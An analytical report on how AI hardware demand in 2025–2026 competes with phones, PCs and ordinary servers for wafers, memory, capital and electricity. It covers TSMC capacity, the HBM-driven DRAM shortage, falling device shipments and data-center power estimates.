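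The AI designers roughly doubled their use of advanced logic wafers in 2025, from about 180,000 to 380,000. But everyone else's use also rose, from 2.3 million to 3.4 million, so the AI designers accounted for only about 15% of the increase. According to Epoch AI, Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. MacRumors' *Rise of AI Is Corroding Apple's Influence Over TSMC* (2026) puts Apple's 2025 TSMC spending at about $24 billion, while the AI designers spent about $15 billion on logic wafers and packaging.

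TSMC's revenue figures suggest a larger shift. Smartphones once brought in nearly half of its revenue, but in the first quarter of 2026 "high-performance computing" brought in 61%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex*. That category includes ordinary PC processors as well as AI accelerators, so the 61% overstates AI's share.

Advanced packaging puts a processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Few products other than AI chips need it, so TSMC's expansion of packaging was mostly new capacity for AI. Capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. According to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), one of the new packaging plants is a former display factory, so its conversion took space from screens rather than from other computing.

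High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. The four American designers increased their purchases of it by about $20 billion in 2025, while the whole market grew by $17 billion, so other buyers' purchases fell. Epoch AI's figures suggest that many of these buyers were Chinese AI companies, which had stockpiled the memory before American export controls cut them off at the end of 2024. Part of the American designers' gain in share therefore came from other AI developers.

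AI chips began competing much more directly with phone chips for production capacity in 2026, when the main AI chips moved to the 3 nm process. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI leaves out.

TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity had reached 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026. Over a full year that would be about 2 million wafers, compared with roughly 1.25 million in 2025. If AI takes 60%, about 0.8 million remain for everything else, perhaps a third fewer than in 2025.

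Phones and PCs may have lost fewer advanced wafers overall than that, because some of their newest chips are moving to the 2 nm process. TrendForce, a market-research firm, reports that monthly 2 nm capacity could rise from 30,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to nearly 100,000 a year later.

But TSMC cannot expand fast enough to supply every customer. Chiam and colleagues expect it to be held back for two years by a lack of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor on which chip factories install their machines. In the meantime, one customer can get more wafers only if another gets fewer. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, and its next 3 nm factory in Taiwan will not start volume production until the first half of 2027, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

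Weak phone sales could free some capacity for AI. Phone chips were due to take 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of these wafers to AI would be enough to make about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and moving 25% would be enough for about 700,000 more, if enough memory and packaging were available.

### A larger share or more output

Suppose AI's share of advanced wafers rises from 5% to 20% over three years while total output grows 10% a year.

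| Wafers per month | Start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 | 26.6 |
| Everything else | 95 | 106.5 |
| Total | 100 | 133.1 |

The number of AI wafers grows by a factor of 4 × 1.1³, or 5.3. On a logarithmic scale, the fourfold rise in AI's share accounts for 83% of that growth and the increase in total output for 17%. The number of wafers for all other products still rises by 12%.

Whether AI took production from other products depends on how much the factories would have expanded without it. If total output would have reached 133 wafers even with AI still at 5, other products would have had 128, and all 21.6 of AI's additional wafers came at their expense. If output would have grown only 4% a year without growth in AI demand, the total would have been 112.5 wafers, and other products would have had 107.5, so they lost only about one wafer to AI. The rise in AI's share is therefore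 not enough to determine how much production AI took from other products.

The same method can be applied to the growth of AI capacity in 2025, with one more factor for the computing power that each wafer provides:

growth in AI capacity = growth in total wafers × growth in AI's share × growth in capacity per wafer

The computing capacity of AI chips sold grew about 2.7-fold that year. Total output of advanced wafers grew by a factor of 1.53, and AI's share of that output grew by a factor of 1.41. The remaining factor of 1.25 is growth in capacity per wafer. On a logarithmic scale, total output accounts for 43% of the growth, AI's share for 35% and capacity per wafer for 22%.

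The last figure is probably too low, because designers also used wafers for chips they had not yet sold. Nvidia, for example, ended the year with about 700,000 unsold H200s. The share figure also depends on small differences between uncertain estimates. In 2026, the move to 3 nm probably made the larger share more important.

Moving a wafer to AI also raises the world's total computing capacity, because AI chips perform more operations per wafer than phone chips do. A wafer yields very roughly 45 working H100s or 550 high-end phone chips. Typical specifications give the following totals:

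| One wafer used for | 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | 32-bit operations per second (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 90,000 | 3,000 |
| Phone chips | 19,000 | 1,100 |

If AI's share of a fixed number of wafers rose from 10% to 20%, the total 8-bit capacity of the chips produced would rise by about 27%, assuming all other wafers were used for phone chips. The gain in 32-bit capacity would be smaller, especially with newer AI chips. AI chips provide more 8-bit capacity per wafer partly because they use far more electricity. The 45 H100s draw about 31 kilowatts at full load, while the 550 phone chips draw perhaps 3 kilowatts. Phone chips also use much of their area for other jobs, such as processing video and camera images.

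### Why AI memory needs more wafer area

Memory is the clearest test of whether production moved from other products to AI. AI servers, phones and PCs all need DRAM, the memory that holds data while a processor works on it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM made by stacking 8 to 12 memory chips and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires, so that the processor can read from the stack quickly. The wires and extra circuits for moving data take up area that could otherwise store data. Stacking also wastes more chips, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of surviving, only 78% of stacks work.

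For example, if HBM needs twice the area to store a gigabyte and a third of its output fails, it takes three times as much wafer area per working gigabyte (2 ÷ (2/3) = 3). S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron puts the actual ratio above three and says it rises with each generation. Chiam and colleagues expect it to approach four with HBM4, which manufacturers introduced in 2026.

An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes about as much wafer area as 860 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 108 phones with 8 gigabytes each. Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. On the same wafer area, memory makers could have produced enough DRAM for 58 million such phones, equal to 18% of all phones shipped that quarter.

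HBM therefore takes up a much larger share of factory capacity than its share of memory. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. At three to four times the area per bit, it would need 22–28% of the wafer area. Total DRAM wafer capacity is still growing, but HBM is absorbing most of the increase.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

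By December 2025, Micron could not meet demand in any part of its business and expected supply to remain short beyond 2026, according to MarketBeat (2025). It raised its planned capital spending to about $20 billion, but a new factory in Idaho would not produce wafers until mid-2027, even on an accelerated schedule. AI contributed to the shortage, but so did memory makers' cuts to investment during a price slump in 2023, which left them with less capacity when demand recovered.

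Because output was almost fixed, higher demand mostly raised prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that world DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments measured in bits rose only about 4%. The contract price of a standard two-gigabyte chip climbed from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. By comparison, TSMC planned to raise its 3 nm prices by up to 15%, so memory was probably the much tighter constraint.

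The shortage has also spread beyond HBM. AI agents run many ordinary programs, so companies need more conventional servers, which use conventional memory. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of other types grew faster. Ordinary server memory has become at least as profitable as HBM, so makers have less reason to convert more production lines to HBM. Much of the competition is now between servers and consumer devices that use similar memory.

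Makers have responded by withdrawing from consumer products. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. According to TrendForce research summarized in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), makers are moving advanced production lines to server memory and phasing out GDDR6, a graphics card memory. The largest makers are also cutting production of DRAM for products such as televisions and home routers, leaving that market mostly to Taiwanese suppliers. Memory for phones is scarce, and the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027.

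Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "quite terrible" that PCs hold so much of the world's limited DRAM, though he later said people had taken his remarks out of context. His point has some basis, since Hilbert and López's figures imply that people used the average PC for less than two hours a day in 2007. Memory in a busy server supports more computing than memory in an idle laptop, but the laptop's owner may value having it available.

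Phone and PC sales have fallen sharply. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 255 million phones in the third quarter, 22% fewer than a year earlier and the steepest fall on record. Memory costs had risen about 350% in a year. The table gives IDC's latest forecasts, as reported in Faisal's *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (2026). The 2025 figures are calculated from the percentage changes.

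| Shipments (million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| PCs | 296 | 255 | 227 |

Forecasters disagree about how long the decline will last. Counterpoint also expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 but only 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). Counterpoint attributes the fall mainly to memory makers favoring AI and servers, and says phone makers are withdrawing cheap models.

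Making less memory for consumer devices would free only part of the production that AI needs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Because HBM takes three times the wafer area per bit, the freed production could make only about 27% of the HBM that buyers want. A fall of 14%, as IDC now expects for both phones and PCs, would cover about 15%. Servers can use ordinary memory directly, so the same production would supply them with more bits than it would as HBM.

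The shortage is continuing, though prices are rising more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices will rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, then rise less or stay flat in each quarter of 2027. Together, the 2027 forecasts imply that prices will rise 8–31% over that year. According to Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026), IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028. High prices also pay for new factories, so once those factories open, additional output may meet some of the AI demand that is now met by moving production away from other uses.

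### How much computing capacity the missing devices would have added

Lost phone and PC sales in 2026 can be roughly compared with the AI capacity added that year. At the start of the year, phone-chip designers were ordering wafers expecting phone sales to grow slightly. Manufacturers would have shipped about 200 million more phones than IDC now expects if phone sales had grown 2%, and about 41 million more PCs if PC sales had stayed flat.

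These phones and PCs could have performed about 1.3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second at the average speeds assumed earlier for devices in use. If AI chip sales reach 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, they will add about 6.6 × 10²². The missing devices' capacity would be about 2% of the new AI capacity, or 4% if new devices are twice as fast as the average one in use.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the loss is about 14% of the new AI capacity, or 28% with faster devices. This assumes that AI chips perform about 30 trillion 32-bit operations per second per H100-equivalent, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do.

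Even these percentages probably overstate the effect on the world's installed capacity, because many people who put off buying a phone or PC keep using their old one. The percentages are also based on the assumption that AI caused the whole shortfall in sales, although other component costs have risen too. The memory shortage is strong evidence that AI is taking production from consumer devices, but this removes much less computing capacity than AI chips add.

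## Spending, servers and electricity moved to AI

Companies can also shift money and electricity from other computing to AI. A cloud company with a fixed budget has to order fewer ordinary servers to buy GPUs, but if its budget grows, it can buy GPUs without cutting its server orders.

### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are among the largest buyers of AI hardware. The table shows their combined spending on buildings and equipment.

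| Year | Capital spending of the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $150 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $230 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | up to $740 billion |

The figures up to 2024 come from the companies' accounts, the 2025 total from Tom's Hardware, and the 2026 plans from a Fortune article of October 2026. These counts differ slightly in how they treat leased equipment.

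Only part of this money goes to AI. Buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. If the five American companies that own 71% of AI capacity bought the same share of those chips, they spent about $140 billion. The chips are roughly half the cost of an AI data center. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the full cost at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. A $43,000 Nvidia B300 needs about two kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling, so the chip costs about $21,500 per kilowatt.

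On those figures, about $280 billion of the $410 billion, or two-thirds, went to AI. That leaves around $130 billion for everything else, plausibly $85 billion to $150 billion. In 2022, when AI was still a small part of spending, the total was $150 billion. Other spending may therefore have fallen somewhat, but most of the AI spending was in addition to what the companies were already spending.

In 2023, total spending stayed flat while Nvidia's AI revenue more than tripled, so the money for AI must have come largely from existing budgets. Some of it came from budgets for things other than computing. Amazon cut its capital spending, mainly on warehouses and delivery, by about $11 billion, while the other three companies spent about $7 billion more.

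The companies have since paid for their expansion mostly with cash from their businesses. The IEA expects capital spending to use almost all of that cash in 2026, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Without AI, much of this money would probably have gone to shareholders or other borrowers rather than into other kinds of computers.

### Ordinary servers

Sales of ordinary servers fell in 2023, which is the best evidence that AI displaced other computing. Estimates of the fall vary widely. TrendForce's *2023 Server Shipment Forecast Downgraded to 5.94% YoY Decline* (2023) predicted a 6% drop in all server shipments, Gartner later put it at 14.5%, and CAICT put it at 21%. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Shares, 2023* attributes that year's growth in server spending to accelerated servers, which contain GPUs or similar chips, and describes the rest of the market as "in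 severe decline".

According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, purchases of AI servers left American cloud companies with less money for general-purpose servers in the second half of 2023. Figures in Fierce Network's *IDC shared cloud continues to lead infrastructure investments* are consistent with this. In the last quarter of 2023, cloud buyers bought 22.8% fewer servers and storage systems than a year earlier but spent 18.5% more, mostly because they were buying more GPU servers.

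But buyers with little interest in GPUs were cutting back too. Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis found in *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027* that demand was weak mainly among ordinary businesses and telecommunications companies. High interest rates discouraged these buyers. TrendForce reported that Dell had a large stock of partly built servers to use up. Blocks and Files cites an analyst who thought Amazon was still absorbing the equipment it had bought during the pandemic.

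Owners were also keeping servers longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the average life of an ordinary server rose from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 years in 2023. If the number of servers in use stayed constant, that would reduce yearly replacements by 23% (1 − 4.4/5.7). This equals the largest estimate of the 2023 decline, but is spread over four years. Servers may have been kept longer for reasons unrelated to AI, although a company saving for GPUs has an extra reason to keep its old servers.

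AI therefore explains part of the 2023 dip, probably the larger part among cloud companies and very little among other businesses. Even if AI had caused the whole dip, the savings would have paid for only part of the AI boom. Buyers were purchasing roughly 14 million servers a year at about $8,000 each, so a 14.5% drop saved around $16 billion, while Nvidia's AI revenue rose by about $27 billion that year. By 2025, spending on AI chips alone was well above the roughly $110 billion spent on all servers in 2022, so canceling every order for an ordinary server could not have paid for it.

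Sales of ordinary servers have since recovered. In the third quarter of 2022, total server revenue was about $27 billion, nearly all of it from ordinary servers. By the second quarter of 2025, ordinary servers alone brought in $33 billion. The next table compares that quarter with the same one a year later, using figures from *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Subtraction gives the revenue of ordinary servers, and dividing revenue by average price gives the number of units.

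| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers, revenue | $33 billion | $51 billion | +56% |
| Ordinary servers, units | 3.4 million | 4.0 million | +17% |
| GPU servers, revenue | $68 billion | $87 billion | +28% |
| GPU servers, units | 0.58 million | 0.51 million | −11% |
| Servers with other accelerators, revenue | $8 billion | $27 billion | +238% |

Revenue from ordinary servers grew faster than revenue from GPU servers over that year, but about two-thirds of the growth in ordinary-server revenue came from higher prices. Memory and other parts had become more expensive, and some customers were buying early to avoid further increases. Unit counts don't include the increase in how much work each server can do. Smith and colleagues note that some processors now have 192 cores, so one processor can do work that used to need two.

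Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter*, wrote that revenue from ordinary servers declined slightly in the first quarter of 2026, but their own totals imply that it rose about 17%, from $31 billion to $36 billion. They may have meant servers with x86 processors (the type that Intel and AMD make), whose revenue fell 2.9%, but that category includes many GPU servers. They also reported that orders were strong and that shortages of memory, processors and hard drives were holding back shipments. If so, AI's demand for memory was limiting shipments of ordinary servers even as revenue from them grew.

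AI also creates demand for ordinary servers. In *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), Seminara says companies racing to adopt AI are short of CPUs as well as GPUs. Sales figures don't show how much of the demand for ordinary servers is due to AI. Without AI, companies might have bought more ordinary servers, because memory would have been cheaper, or fewer, because they would have had no AI agents to run.

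### Nvidia's gaming and data-center revenue

Nvidia sells graphics cards to households and AI chips to data centers, so its accounts show both markets side by side.

| Nvidia's revenue, year to January ($ billion) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 12.5 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| Data center | 10.6 | 15.0 | 47.5 | 115.2 |

Gaming revenue fell from 54% to 9% of the two combined, but it hardly changed in dollars. It dropped sharply only once, in the year to January 2023, when PC sales were falling after the pandemic and cryptocurrency miners had stopped buying cards. That was mostly before the rush for H100s. In the nine months to October 2025, gaming brought in $12.3 billion, more than in the whole previous fiscal year. AI does not seem to have reduced Nvidia's gaming revenue by then. However, households may have received fewer cards for their money, and these figures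 predate the worst of the memory shortage.

### Electricity

Electricity use can help check estimates of AI's growth without depending on number formats, because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whatever the chip is calculating.

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the world's data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that AI-focused data centers used 50% more. The split between AI-focused and conventional data centers in the next table is calculated from those rates, the IEA's projections for 2030, and the 40% growth in conventional data centers' electricity use from 2025 to 2030 shown in *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026).

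| Electricity use (terawatt-hours) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) | Growth in 2025 | Annual growth, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | 93 | 139 | 465 | 50% | 27% |
| Conventional data centers | 322 | 346 | 485 | 7% | 7% |
| Total | 415 | 485 | 950 | 17% | 14% |

AI-focused data centers accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in data center electricity use in 2025. Conventional data centers also used more electricity than in 2024.

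Electricity use grew 50% in the same year that the stock of AI compute nearly tripled. Efficiency explains part of the difference. AI chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so 50% more power supports about 2.1 times the capacity (1.5 × 1.4). The IEA's category also covers whole buildings. Its 139 terawatt-hours average 16 gigawatts over the year, but all the AI chips sold by late 2025 could draw only a little over 10 gigawatts, and many of them arrived during the year. Much of the electricity must therefore go to cooling, networks, CPUs and other equipment, some of which was there before the new chips.

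The IEA also tracks the largest AI sites by satellite and found that their power capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which is equivalent to at least doubling each year. Multiplying that annual growth by the same efficiency gain gives 2.9-fold growth in computing capacity, close to the 2.8-fold growth of the stock in the chip sales data. Only the power growth in this check is independent of the number format, because the efficiency gain varies with it.

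Smith and colleagues estimate that U.S. data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They calculate that this use grew 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, and project that it will grow 29% in 2026. In their central projection for 2030, data centers use 649 terawatt-hours, of which AI servers use about 357 and ordinary servers about 68. Cooling, power losses, storage and networks account for the rest.

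The same study estimates that the number of American servers without AI accelerators rose from about 16 million in 2018 to 27 million in 2024, or 9% a year. Roughly half of that growth comes from the assumption that owners keep servers longer, so the increase is weaker evidence of new investment than it looks. Still, the estimates suggest that the 2023 dip in sales slowed the growth of ordinary computing without reversing it.

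Electricity use also depends on how busy the machines are. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as:

average power = power when working × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Smith and colleagues' electricity total for 2030 rises from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours, with no additional hardware, when they change two assumptions about servers that run AI models: idle power rises from 20% to 30% of rated power, and the share of time spent working rises from 20% to 30%. If a server draws its full rated power when working, these changes raise its average draw from 36% of rated power (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) to 51%, so it uses 42% more electricity. Smith and colleagues have few measurements to show which assumptions are right.

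The forecasts are even less certain. In 2025 the IEA projected about 430 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2030, a third less than the laboratory's forecast, although the two use similar methods. The laboratory's figure is somewhat too high because it assumes that every custom AI chip, such as Google's TPU, goes to an American data center. The IEA has kept its world forecast close to the 2025 version because shortages of memory, transformers and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. In November 2026 the IEA again warned that demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

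Its central case also implies that growth in spending will slow sharply. It includes $3.9 trillion of data-center investment from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year, and the leading companies already plan to spend about $715 billion in 2026.

Competition for power is easier to see locally than in national totals. In Texas, large customers waiting for a grid connection, mostly data centers, had requested over 230 gigawatts by January 2026, up from 63 gigawatts in December 2024. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, but a company planning an ordinary data center has to wait in the same queue. Some power has moved to AI directly from other computing. In June 2024, the bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to host about 200 megawatts of AI hardware for CoreWeave, about 2% of the power that the AI chips sold by late 2025 could draw.

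### A larger share for the leading developers

The leading AI developers can also expand by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing capacity, which does not increase the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of each year, based on the power capacity the company has disclosed.

| End of year | OpenAI's power (gigawatts) | OpenAI's capacity (thousand H100e) | AI compute stock (million H100e) | OpenAI's share |
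|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103 | 2.0 | 5.2% |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386 | 7.2 | 5.4% |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743 | 20.4 | 8.5% |

The stock includes chips that owners had not yet installed, so OpenAI's share of working capacity was higher, about 11% at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025, the product of a 2.8-fold increase in the stock and a 1.6-fold increase in OpenAI's share of it. On a logarithmic scale, the larger share accounts for 31% of the growth. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e, so this contribution could be anywhere from 11% to 40%. The contribution in 2024 was only about 3%.

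OpenAI could grow this much without taking many existing chips from others. It started with 5% of the stock and added about 1.4 million H100e in 2025, roughly 10% of all the capacity sold that year. Over the two years, its capacity grew 17-fold while the stock grew 10-fold, so OpenAI's growth rate is a poor estimate of the world's.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's existing Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e. That equals a quarter of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, but the deal added no chips to the world's stock. Meta was using about half of its AI chips in mid-2025 to recommend posts and advertisements, and has probably moved some of them to its frontier models since then. The price of renting a GPU also rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Smaller developers, universities and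 others who rent GPUs therefore pay more for the same chips.

The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of working capacity under the same installation assumption. They can still grow faster than the total, but not for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined share of 20% and kept quadrupling their capacity each year while world capacity tripled, their share would exceed 80% after five years.
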